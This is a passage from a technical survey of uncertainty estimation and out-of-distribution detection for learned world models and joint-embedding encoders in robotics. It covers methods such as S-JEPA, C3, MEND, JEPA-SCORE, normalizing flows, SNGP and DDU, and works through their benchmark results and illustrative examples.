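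Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, make z random. Their model, S-JEPA, hides parts of a photograph and predicts the embeddings of the hidden parts, s_y, from the embeddings of the visible ones, s_x. During training, one small network computes a Gaussian distribution q(z | s_x, s_y) from both parts. Another computes p(z | s_x) from the visible part alone. The loss is

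L = E_q‖s_y − g(s_x, z)‖² + β · KL(q(z | s_x, s_y) ‖ p(z | s_x)),

where g is the predictor and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours values of z that help to identify the hidden content. The second penalizes information in z that the visible part could not have suggested.

After training, the hidden part of the image is no longer available, so S-JEPA draws z from p(z | s_x) several times and runs the predictor on each draw. The uncertainty of an image patch is the variance of its predicted embedding across the draws, averaged over the coordinates. Dreamer uses a similar pair of distributions, but S-JEPA has no decoder that reconstructs the image. In a world model, s_x would correspond to the current state and action, and s_y to the next state. But S-JEPA's training and uncertainty tests used ImageNet photographs, and no experiment involved actions or a robot.

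Over patches pooled from 3,000 images, this variance had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the prediction error. Within single images, the correlation averaged only 0.16 and was positive in 76 percent of cases. The pooled figure includes differences between easy and hard images, so the variance is better at identifying a difficult image than at locating the error inside it. A robot pushing a block would also need to know whether the uncertainty is in the block or the wall behind it.

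The spread was also too narrow. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured calibration at 19 levels from 5 to 95 percent. For each level, they computed the value below which that percentage of outcomes should fall, then measured the percentage that actually fell below it. The calibration error is the average gap between the two percentages. S-JEPA's raw spread gave an error of 0.180, only about a quarter lower than the 0.237 of I-JEPA, which has no spread. A point prediction scores 0.237 when half of all outcomes fall on each side of it.

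Multiplying every predicted standard deviation by the same factor reduced the error to 0.068. The factor came from 500 images, and the test used 500 others. The rescaled variances also gave a better negative log-likelihood (0.63) than a constant variance with the same means (0.98), so they contain information beyond their overall scale. But a common factor does not change the order of the variances, so their correlations with error remain weak.

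One likely reason for the narrow spread is that the draws leave out the noise that the loss assumes around each output. Rescaling can only partly make up for this. If two patches have variances of 0.1 and 0.4 across the draws and each lacks 0.5 of noise, the correct variances are 0.6 and 0.9, and no single factor produces both. Increasing the number of draws from 5 to 50 lowered the calibration error only from 0.184 to 0.181.

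S-JEPA takes little compute to run. It has about 1 percent more parameters than I-JEPA, though each uncertainty estimate requires several passes through the predictor. The random variable did not harm the learned features. A linear classifier on the smaller S-JEPA model reached 73.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 72.9 percent for I-JEPA.

Training can produce a predictor that does not use z, because the visible part already provides much of the information. All draws of z then give the same output, so the uncertainty is zero for easy and hard predictions alike, which makes it dangerous to use as a confidence signal.

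Even when z works as intended, the spread reflects the ambiguity that a single set of weights has learned from its training data. The loss does not force p(z | s_x) to widen for an object absent from that data. Giakoumoglou and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and ensembles, which target epistemic uncertainty.

Another option is to model context and target embeddings together, as Huang does with Gaussian joint embeddings. The prediction and its covariance then follow from the joint distribution by a formula. With a single Gaussian, the covariance of the target t given the context c is

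Σₜₜ − Σₜ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ Σ꜀ₜ,

which does not contain the value of c. The model therefore states the same uncertainty for a familiar context and for an unfamiliar one. Huang's extension uses a mixture of Gaussians, whose weights depend on the context, so the predicted spread can vary. Far from all the data, however, the weights still add up to one. The forecast then comes from whichever components fit least badly, and its spread need not be large.

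### Ambiguous inputs and wrong answers

A score's correlation with error cannot show whether it measures ambiguity correctly, because a model can be wrong about a clear case and right about an ambiguous one. *Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) tests this more directly by adding a known amount of ambiguity to the data.

In Var-JEPA, both encoders output distributions, and the predictor outputs a mean and a variance for the target embedding:

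p(s_y | s_x, z) = N(μ(s_x, z), Σ(s_x, z)).

Unlike S-JEPA, the model also has decoders that reconstruct the original data. A single training objective combines the reconstruction errors with KL terms that keep the distributions close to their priors. The version that Gögl and Yau tested works on tables, where each row is an example and each column a feature. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every pixel became a column. They mixed each image x with random noise r:

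x′ = (1 − a)x + a·r,

with a between 0 and 0.75. In a synthetic dataset with three classes, they shifted some rows towards the wrong class.

The Var-JEPA paper compares the model's uncertainty with four other methods applied to the same embeddings. Two use the output probabilities of a linear classifier. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a network 20 times with different units switched off at random, and the fourth is an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the most ambiguous quarter of the examples and the area under the risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate on the remaining examples as the most uncertain ones are discarded. A lower area is better.

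| Method | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, MNIST | Risk–coverage area, synthetic | Risk–coverage area, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Var-JEPA uncertainty | 0.805 | 0.986 | 0.209 | 0.123 |
| Classifier entropy | 0.692 | 0.773 | 0.272 | 0.054 |
| One minus top probability | 0.668 | 0.764 | 0.267 | 0.054 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.599 | 0.763 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Ensemble | 0.612 | 0.782 | 0.011 | 0.028 |

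On both datasets, Var-JEPA is the best method for finding ambiguous inputs, but dropout and the ensemble are much better at avoiding wrong answers. On MNIST, even the two simple classifier scores are better than Var-JEPA at avoiding them. Some of this gap may come from the classifiers, because a more accurate classifier lowers the area regardless of how well its uncertainty ranks the examples. Still, a robot needs a warning about wrong predictions, and a noisy camera image is only one possible cause of them.

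The uncertainty in this test also comes from a distribution conditioned on the complete row, including the target. It measures how precisely the model can embed data it already has. A robot has no image of the future when it chooses an action, so it would have to rely on the predictor's own variance, Σ(s_x, z), which this comparison does not measure.

Discarding uncertain examples can hurt performance on rare cases. On a dataset of credit card defaults, dropping the most uncertain half raised a small network's accuracy from 81.8 to 84.1 percent. But its F1 score, which depends more on how well the network finds the rarer class, fell from 0.797 to 0.780. The retained half may therefore contain mostly easy examples of the common class.

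### Training a confidence output

A model can learn to predict its own errors instead of inferring confidence from a spread. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called C3. Its video model predicts future frames in latent space from the current frame and the robot's actions. An additional network takes the video model's internal features and outputs a confidence q between 0 and 1 for every element of the predicted latent grid.

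The training label for each element records whether its error is within a tolerance ε:

y = 1 if |x̂ − x| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The network trains on these labels with the Brier score or with cross-entropy, both proper scoring rules. For a given input, let p be the true probability that y = 1. The expected Brier score is

E(q − y)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

so the best output is q = p. As with any squared error, the best output is the mean outcome, but the mean of a yes-or-no label is the probability itself.

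C3 does not have to assume that errors are Gaussian. One version has a fixed tolerance, another assigns probabilities to several error ranges, and a third takes the tolerance ε as an input, so the user can choose it after training. Gradients from the confidence loss do not reach the video model, and its image quality did not suffer.

On 83 test recordings from DROID, a varied collection of robot-arm data, C3 had an expected calibration error of 0.073. The largest gap in any one confidence bin was 0.174. Mei and colleagues report corresponding values of 0.100 and 0.171 for a model trained on Bridge, which contains recordings of WidowX arms in 24 environments. It is unclear whether the Bridge figures describe ordinary or unfamiliar conditions. The model tended to be underconfident when the tolerance was tight. Its calibration error rose to about 0.33 when it generated video with diffusion forcing,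 a technique that gives each frame its own noise level.

Confidence was well calibrated but did not closely track the size of the errors. A perfect signal would have a strongly negative correlation with error, but on Bridge the correlation was −0.37 for the fixed tolerance and −0.17 for the adjustable one, and on DROID it was −0.15. In a separate comparison, C3 reached −0.36, while the variance between repeatedly generated videos, a measure much like inter-seed variance, reached 0.42. The second figure is positive because variance measures uncertainty rather than confidence. Repeated sampling was thus slightly more informative, but it requires several full generations, while C3 requires one.

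Averaging over a whole video can hide poor calibration where it matters. Most elements of these predictions have small errors. Suppose 95 percent of the elements show a static background and have a confidence gap of 0.02, while the 5 percent around the gripper and block fall in other bins and have a gap of 0.50. The calibration error is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.044, which looks excellent even though the confidence is badly wrong where the gripper touches the block.

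Mei and colleagues also tested C3 on a real WidowX arm under five kinds of unfamiliar conditions: new background objects, changed lighting, extra clutter, new target objects and a gripper with a towel or toy attached. They recorded 10 trajectories under each condition and generated videos from the same actions. Confidence fell in areas where the model invented or distorted objects. Under extreme lighting, the model recoloured the scene to resemble its training data, and confidence was low in the recoloured areas. Overall calibration was only slightly worse than under ordinary conditions.

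These results are encouraging, but they come from only 50 trajectories and are presented mostly as example heatmaps and a calibration plot. They do not show how many bad predictions C3 would catch at a given false alarm rate. Several of the changes also affected appearance more than physics. For example, the objects on the gripper were too light to noticeably alter the arm's motion. A block that looks familiar but slides differently would be a harder test.

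The mathematical guarantee applies only to data like the training data, as Mei and colleagues acknowledge. In an under-represented region, the confidence network has few errors to learn from, just as the video model has few examples.

### Uncertainty over longer horizons

A score for each step of a rollout does not capture the error accumulated over earlier steps. At step 10, for example, an ensemble compares its members' predictions from the same imagined state. If the imagined block is already five centimetres from the real one, the members may still agree on where the imagined block will go next. Berger and colleagues observed a related problem, in which disagreement falls during long rollouts.

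A simple model shows how errors can accumulate. Let each step multiply the existing error by a and add independent noise with variance s². After h steps the variance of the error is

s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(h−1))).

If a is 1, the variance after ten steps is 10s². If a is 1.2, so that small differences grow, it is about 85s². If a is 0.5, it levels off at about 1.33s². How fast the variance should grow therefore depends on the task, and a robot needs a different margin for balancing a block on its edge than for sliding it across a rough table.

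*Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) first trains a world model on videos without recorded actions. This makes the future especially ambiguous, because the same image can precede many different movements. An ensemble predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and an additional loss term encourages the predicted variance to increase with that distance. After further training for control, the model outperformed earlier methods on simulated tasks from MetaWorld, the DeepMind Control Suite and RoboDesk.

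Better control suggests that this kind of pretraining is useful, but it does not show that the variances are calibrated. The predicted variance can correctly grow with the horizon but at the wrong rate. Uncertainty should also sometimes shrink. A block pushed towards the corner of a tray may take many paths, but nearly all of them end in the corner, so its final position can be easier to predict than its position halfway there. A loss that favours growing variance could make the model overstate its uncertainty in such a task. Measuring how often outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals, for each task and horizon, would reveal both errors.

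## Distance and density scores for detecting unfamiliar latent states

Several predictors can agree on a wrong forecast, so a robot also needs a check that does not rely on their agreement. Distance and density scores compare a latent state with those in the training recordings. A state far from all of them is in a region that the recordings under-represent. A state close to some of them may still lead to a wrong prediction, for example if the robot takes an unfamiliar action there.

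### Distance to the nearest training states

The simplest score requires no extra training. A program encodes a sample of training images once and stores the embeddings in a bank. For each new latent state z, it finds the k closest entries, z₍₁₎ to z₍ₖ₎, and averages their distances:

s(z) = (1/k) Σ ‖z − z₍ᵢ₎‖.

The choice of k determines how many examples make a region familiar. With k = 1, one stray recording of a fast push is enough to make similar states look familiar. With k = 50, two such recordings hardly lower the score, because the other 48 neighbours are further away.

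*ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) applied this score to LeWorldModel with k = 50 and a bank of 1,500 frames. Each embedding has 192 coordinates, so the bank holds 288,000 numbers. The planner tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and predicts five steps for each sequence, which makes 45,000 imagined states per plan. Scoring all of them would take about 13 billion multiplications, a small workload for a graphics processor.

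Fang and colleagues ran 200 episodes per task and scored the real camera frames. They averaged the score over the last three steps of each episode and measured how well this average identified failed episodes. The table gives the AUROC for three versions of the score, computed from the true simulator state, from features inside the encoder averaged over image patches, and from the final embedding that the planner uses.

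| Task | True state | Patch features | Planning embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| OGBench-Cube (robot arm) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

With 200 episodes, chance can move an AUROC by about 0.04, so none of the results for the planning embedding is clearly different from guessing. The formula was the same in every column, so the signal was lost in the representation. When Fang and colleagues retrained the model with a loss that preserves relative distances between patch features and also changed the Gaussian regularizer, the AUROC in the planning embedding rose to 0.75, 0.64 and 0.69.

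These figures do not show that the score gives early warning of failure. A failed episode may simply end in an unusual place, and the last three steps would show that only after the failure.

### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, but training data usually vary more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It requires only the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training embeddings:

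D(z)² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

An example latent space has two coordinates, one for the gripper's position and one for the block's. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the gripper pushes the block. The table compares two new states.

| Gripper | Block | Euclidean distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

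The first state is more unusual by Euclidean distance, while the second, in which the gripper has moved right and the block left, is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance. Each coordinate of the second state is ordinary, but the combination almost never occurs in training.

For 192 coordinates, Σ has 36,864 entries, so the score takes less computation than searching the bank. DINO-WM's latent state is a grid of 196 patches with 384 numbers each, or 75,264 coordinates. Its full covariance matrix would have 5.7 billion entries, and inverting it would require either more than 75,000 training frames or added regularization. A common shortcut keeps only the variance of each coordinate. In the example above, it reproduces the Euclidean distances and picks the wrong state.

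The score also assumes that the training data form a single cloud. Suppose a divider splits the table, and the block's coordinate is close to −3 or 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each. The overall mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3.04. A state at 0, with the block inside the divider, has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while a typical state at 3 has a distance of 0.99. A nearest-neighbour search would correctly place the state at 0 farther from the training data.

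### Densities from normalizing flows

A normalizing flow can fit data with several clusters. It is an invertible network f that maps each latent state h to a point f(h), and training makes these points follow a standard Gaussian distribution p_Z. The density of the original state is then

ln p(h) = ln p_Z(f(h)) + ln |det ∂f/∂h|.

The second term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes space around h. For a general network this determinant would be expensive, so flows use layers that make it easy to compute. An affine coupling layer, for example, splits its input into two halves, h₁ and h₂. It leaves h₁ unchanged and replaces h₂ with

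h₂ · exp(a(h₁)) + b(h₁),

where a and b are ordinary networks. The log-determinant of the layer is the sum of the outputs of a. At run time, the score is −ln p(h), and it takes one pass through the flow.

*RC-NF* (2026) uses such a flow to monitor robot arms. The network models the path of the target object given the task and the robot's state, and the path's negative log-probability is the anomaly score. Conditioning matters because a block movement that is normal while the gripper is pushing can be abnormal otherwise.

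### Why high likelihood does not mean familiar

A flow can assign high density to a state unlike anything in its training set. The best-known evidence comes from images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that Glow, a flow, assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from SVHN than to the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles it was trained on. For versions of Glow with a constant log-determinant, the paper shows that this would happen whatever the network's parameters. It concludes that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than image content.

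This can happen even with a perfect density model. Suppose the training embeddings follow a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions, the distribution that LeWorldModel's regularizer pushes embeddings toward. Their squared length averages 192, with a standard deviation of about 20, so nearly all of them lie in a thin shell about 13.9 from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, even though no training states lie there. Unfamiliar states with the same mean but half the standard deviation have an average squared length of 48. Log-density equals −½‖z‖² plus a constant, so theirs is higher than that of the training data by an average of (192 − 48)/2 = 72.

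Nearest-neighbour distance can fail in the same way. In this example, two training states are typically 19.6 apart, but an unfamiliar state is only 15.5 from a typical training state. The effect may be weaker in practice because real embeddings do not fill all 192 dimensions evenly. But shrunken embeddings do occur. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) studied an image-training method with the same regularizer and found that the rest of its loss favours smaller embeddings for more ambiguous images. An ambiguous camera view could therefore look more familiar than a clear one.

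One response is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether the average log-likelihood of a small batch is close to the average for the training data. This test would catch the shrunken states above. It failed for a flow trained on celebrity photographs, because CIFAR images had an average log-likelihood even closer to the training average than new celebrity photographs did. A robot would also have to collect a batch first, and consecutive camera frames are too similar to count as independent examples.

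Computing the density of embeddings instead of pixels removes some of the low-level image statistics, but a density always depends on the coordinates. If an encoder stretches the region of fast pushes tenfold along one coordinate, the density there falls to a tenth, even though the number of recordings is the same. This problem still influences the choice of methods. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) cites it as a weakness of density models, especially flows, for detecting robot failures.

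### MEND

A density model can also judge a predicted state by asking whether it could follow from the current one. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, do this for a frozen DINO-WM. They call a prediction a hallucination if the environment could not produce it from the current state and action. This covers two kinds of error: states that no action could reach, such as an agent inside a wall, and states that only a different action could reach. Bayes' rule separates the two:

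p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ∝ p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ) · p(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁).

The first factor measures whether the next state is reachable at all, and the second whether the action explains the change.

MEND estimates the first factor without computing a density. It trains a network s to output the *score*, which in statistics means the gradient of the log-density. Training uses only real transitions. The program takes a true next state, adds Gaussian noise ε scaled by σ, and minimizes

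E σ² ‖s(zₜ₊₁ + σε | zₜ, σ) + ε/σ‖².

Denoising score matching trains a network to point from a corrupted state back towards valid next states. The best possible output is the gradient of the log-density after smoothing with noise of size σ. Training uses neither the world model's predictions nor labels for right and wrong predictions.

At run time, the program feeds in the predicted state ẑₜ₊₁ and computes

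D = ‖s(ẑₜ₊₁ | zₜ, σ)‖².

If only one next state is valid and the prediction is a distance r away from it, the gradient has length r/σ², so D = r²/σ⁴ and doubling the distance quadruples the detector's output. The detector has 10.3 million parameters and was trained on about 500 trajectories. Running it takes about half as much compute as one step of the world model.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on two simulated navigation tasks. They labelled the half of the predictions with larger errors as wrong and the other half as correct. Their baseline was a single Gaussian with a separate variance for each coordinate.

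| Task | MEND, AUROC | Single Gaussian, AUROC | MEND, locating wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| PointMaze | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The last column shows how well each image patch's part of the gradient identifies the patches with large errors. It is the area under the precision–recall curve, for which random guessing gives 0.50. MEND detects bad predictions better on Wall than on PointMaze, but it locates errors better on PointMaze, where the agent occupies only a small part of the image. Its advantage over the Gaussian is clear on Wall and modest on PointMaze. A fixed split at the median does not show how large an error has to be before a plan fails.

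The second factor, which involves the action, did not help. To estimate it, Alrasheed and colleagues trained an inverse model to predict the action from two consecutive states, and used its squared error as the detector. The AUROC on Wall was 0.49. The world model receives the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions tend to be consistent with that action. For example, if the command is "move left" and the predicted agent passes left through a wall, the inverse model correctly recovers "left" and its error is small. Giving the action to the score network did not help either, with an AUROC of 0.799 against 0.801 without it.

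MEND therefore has no working defence against a prediction that is reachable but matches a different action. This is a serious gap for models that partly ignore their action inputs, a failure Hansen and Wang found in simulation.

The gradient can also be used to correct the prediction, because ẑₜ₊₁ + σ²s estimates the nearest valid state. One correction reduced the latent error by 6.4 percent on Wall and 3.0 percent on PointMaze, and improved at least 98 percent of the predictions. In rollouts on Wall with a correction at every step, the error was reduced by 8.2 percent at the first step and 3.5 percent at the ninth.

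The gains are small because much of the error lies along the set of valid states, known as the data manifold. Suppose the valid states form a horizontal line, the true next state is at (0, 0) and the prediction is at (3, 1). The error is 3.16. A perfect correction moves the prediction straight down to (3, 0), which reduces the error by only 5 percent, to 3. In a pushing task, (3, 0) might represent the block three centimetres too far along the table. That scene is possible, so the detector would not flag it and the correction would not change it.

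D can also be zero when a prediction averages two outcomes. If the block may spin left or right and the prediction falls exactly halfway between, the pulls towards the two valid states cancel. A density would be low there if σ is small compared with the gap between the states. Alrasheed and colleagues have tested MEND only in deterministic environments and name random dynamics as the next step. They have not tested whether it improves a robot's control.

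### JEPA-SCORE

Some encoders may contain a density estimate already. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, derive one from the way joint-embedding models learn. As in LeWorldModel, training pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian, so the encoder has to stretch regions with many training images and compress regions with few. Measuring how much it stretches the space around an image x therefore gives an estimate of the data density there:

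JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ ln σₖ(J(x)).

J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each embedding coordinate with respect to each pixel. Its singular values σₖ measure how strongly the encoder stretches small changes to the image in different directions. Here a high value means a familiar image.

In one dimension, suppose 90 percent of the recorded pushes have speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10 percent between 1 and 2, and the encoder spreads all of them evenly over an interval of length 1. The slow pushes then fill 0.9 of that interval and the fast ones 0.1, so the encoder's slope is 0.9 for slow pushes and 0.1 for fast ones. The logarithms of these slopes, −0.11 and −2.30, differ by ln 9, which is exactly the difference in log-density. The same argument works for Gaussian embeddings with many dimensions because they lie close to a sphere and cover it almost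 evenly.

This may also explain why distances within such an embedding can be uninformative. If the encoder has evened out the density, a nearest-neighbour search has few density differences left to detect.

The evidence that JEPA-SCORE tracks density is strongest on artificial data. Balestriero and colleagues found correlations of 0.64 to 0.94 between the score and the true log-density on mixtures of Gaussians with 64 to 512 input dimensions. They also report that handwritten digits and galaxy images had lower scores than ImageNet photographs in pretrained image models, most clearly in models with larger training sets. They show these results as distributions and give no AUROC, so the rates of missed cases and false alarms are unknown.

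Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026), in *LeCellModel*, test this more directly in biology. They trained an encoder on gene activity in single cells, 1 to 10 percent of which had received an immune signal, without labelling which ones. On three of four combinations of signal and cell type, JEPA-SCORE detected the signalled cells better than seven other density and reconstruction scores when those cells made up more than 1 percent of the data. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores in the same embedding did worse than chance. However, the training set included these rare cells, and Karin and colleagues leave open how the score behaves for cells outside that set, which is the case comparable to a robot meeting a steel block for the first time.

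The theory also holds only for a perfectly trained model. If ambiguous images have smaller embeddings, as *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* reports, the embeddings do not cover a sphere evenly, and the Jacobian captures only part of the density.

JEPA-SCORE needs no bank and no extra network, but it takes a lot of computation. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and an embedding of 384 numbers, the Jacobian has about 58 million entries. Karin and colleagues used a small encoder and estimate that a transformer with more than 100 million parameters would need about 2,000 times as much computation per cell. *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) reduces the computation with a randomized method that estimates only the largest singular values. About ten were enough to steer an image generator towards rare images. Ten may not be enough to detect unfamiliar states,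 because the discarded values can add up to a large error.

### Before the action or after it

JEPA-SCORE takes an image as input, so it can score the current camera image but not an imagined latent state, unless a decoder first turns that state into an image. Nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and flow scores work on any latent state, MEND was built for predicted ones, and the round-trip residual also works on imagined states. A planner can therefore use these scores to reject an action before the robot carries it out. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) extended DINO-WM in this way, using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to keep imagined trajectories close to the training data. In simulated robot tasks, the planner needed less training data than earlier methods.

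Surprise is available only after the action, because it compares the prediction with the next observation. In Dreamer, it is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the dynamics predictor's, the same quantity that training reduces:

KL(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)).

Suppose the model gives a 90 percent chance that a push will slide the block and a 10 percent chance that it will tip the block over. If the next image shows a slide with 99 percent certainty, the surprise is 0.07. If it shows a tipped block with the same certainty, the surprise is 2.22.

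The extra observation can make detection more reliable. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, compared a flow with a network that predicts where objects will move and raises an alarm when they end up elsewhere. Both learned only from successful demonstrations. On a conveyor-belt waste-sorting task, each method raised false alarms on about 20 percent of normal steps, but the prediction error caught 82 percent of the failures and the flow caught 70 percent. On a table-setting task, the two methods performed about equally well. The flow's results varied more between training runs on both tasks. The inputs were tracked object positions, so the comparison may not carry over to a world model's embeddings.

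Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use surprise to deal with faulty sensors. Surprise rose as they added more noise to the images. When a robot has several sensors, their method looks for the combination of sensors that gives the lowest surprise and ignores the others. In driving simulations with up to five failed sensors and at least one still working, this preserved more of the agent's performance than the alternatives they tested.

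With only one camera, the method uses reconstruction error instead. It rejects an image if the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, and the agent continues with the state its world model predicted. The error doesn't depend on the preceding frames, so it measures whether the image looks familiar rather than whether the model predicted it. When most input frames were corrupted, a similar filter raised a quality score for videos generated by Cosmos, a large video model, from 0.755 to 0.810.

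Discarding surprising observations is sensible when the sensor is at fault, as it was in all of these tests. But surprise is equally high when the image is accurate and the world model is wrong. If a steel block stops much sooner than the model predicted, a robot that discards the image will keep planning as if the block had reached the mark.

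## Encoders that map unfamiliar inputs to familiar embeddings

A distance or density score can flag an unfamiliar object only if the encoder gives that object an unfamiliar embedding. In a failure called feature collapse, the encoder discards the details that distinguish the new object and places it among familiar ones, so its estimated uncertainty is low.

### How training produces collapse

Suppose every block in the training recordings is wooden and the blocks come in four colours, one of them grey. Colour has no effect on how a wooden block slides, so the encoder can drop surface appearance and keep only position and shape. A bare steel block then gets the same embedding as a wooden block in the same place, even though the camera image shows the difference. The ensemble members all predict a long slide, the nearest training states are close and the density is high.

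Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, analyse this with an idealized training loss called the information bottleneck:

L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y).

Here x is the image, z is the embedding, y is the quantity the network is trained to predict, and I is the mutual information between two variables. If the four colours are equally common, keeping colour adds 2 bits to the first term and nothing to the second, so the embedding with the lowest loss contains no information about colour. The paper proves that the same holds for any detail independent of y, including when y comes from a self-supervised task. No score computed from such an embedding can recover the detail.

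In one of the paper's examples, a self-supervised network had to detect unfamiliar facial expressions, but its features responded only weakly to the eyebrows and mouth. Real networks do not minimize this loss exactly, so they may keep some details they do not need, but training does not guarantee that they will keep the detail that matters later.

### The two-sided Lipschitz condition

One way to rule out collapse is to tie distances between embeddings to distances between images. For an encoder h and any two images x and x′, the two-sided (or bi-Lipschitz) condition is

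L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′), with 0 < L₁ < L₂.

The lower bound keeps different inputs from collapsing to the same embedding. If the images of the steel and wooden blocks are 5 apart and L₁ is 0.2, their embeddings are at least 1 apart. The upper bound limits how far a small change in the input can move the embedding, since harmless noise could otherwise make every frame look unfamiliar. If camera noise changes an image by 0.1 and L₂ is 2, the embedding moves by at most 0.2.

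An encoder with fewer outputs than pixels must map some different images to the same embedding, so it cannot satisfy the lower bound for all possible images. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges this and aims only to preserve distances approximately.

The choice of d is a bigger problem. Take greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and a block that covers 10 by 10 pixels.

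| Change in the scene | Pixels affected | Change per pixel | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room gets slightly darker | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Steel replaces wood | 100 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The block moves 10 pixels | 200 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| The block moves 50 pixels | 200 | 0.5 | 7.1 |

Measured by pixel distance, a slightly darker room is twice as unusual as a steel block, and a short slide is as large a change as a long one. An encoder that preserved pixel distances would pass these faults on to every score that uses its embeddings. Liu and colleagues' theory allows any suitable distance, such as similarity of meaning for sentences, but the technique they use to enforce the condition controls Euclidean distance. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that this mismatch is why stronger regularization did not reliably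 improve the methods they tested.

### SNGP

Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes an ordinary classifier in two places. It first constrains the hidden layers. The network must consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g changes by at most α times as much as its input, with α below 1, the correction cannot cancel the difference between two inputs. For a stack of n blocks, the bounds are

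L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ.

Ten blocks with α = 0.1 give bounds of 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5, the bounds are 0.001 and 58, and the lower bound would permit near-total collapse.

Spectral normalization keeps α small. At each training step, the program estimates λ, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix W can stretch a vector. If λ exceeds a limit c, the program replaces W with cW/λ. A very small c would force the network to do little more than copy its input, so Liu and colleagues tune c on validation data. If c is 1 or more, the formula no longer guarantees a positive lower bound.

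SNGP then replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from the training data. With a single training embedding h₁ and negligible noise, the variance at h is

v(h) = 1 − exp(−‖h − h₁‖²).

The variance is 0 at h₁, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The larger the variance, the closer the class probabilities move to an even split. An exact Gaussian process requires too much computation for large training sets, so SNGP approximates it with 1,024 random cosine functions of the embedding. The calculation takes one pass through the network. But if the encoder maps a steel block exactly to h₁, the variance is zero, which is why SNGP also needs the constraint on the hidden layers.

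Liu and colleagues tested each change separately. The table gives the ECE on artificially corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the AUROC for two detection tasks. One task was to tell house numbers (SVHN) from CIFAR-10 photographs. The other was to recognize requests to a chatbot that none of its 150 services could handle.

| Model | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, chatbot requests |
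|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.103 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.150 | 0.074 | 0.945 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.100 | 0.049 | 0.964 | 0.941 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.099 | 0.045 | 0.960 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.947 | 0.964 |

SNGP roughly matched an ensemble with a fraction of the compute. On CIFAR-10, however, nearly all of the gain came from the Gaussian process, and adding spectral normalization made no clear difference. Combining the two helped substantially only on the chatbot task. The image results are therefore weak evidence that spectral normalization prevents collapse, although residual connections may already preserve enough distance without it.

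### DDU

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that a well-regularized encoder makes the special output layer unnecessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. After training, the program passes the training images through the network once and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. The density of a new embedding z is

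q(z) = Σ q(z | y) · q(y),

where the sum runs over the classes y. A low density signals epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, the entropy of the class probabilities shows whether the image is ambiguous.

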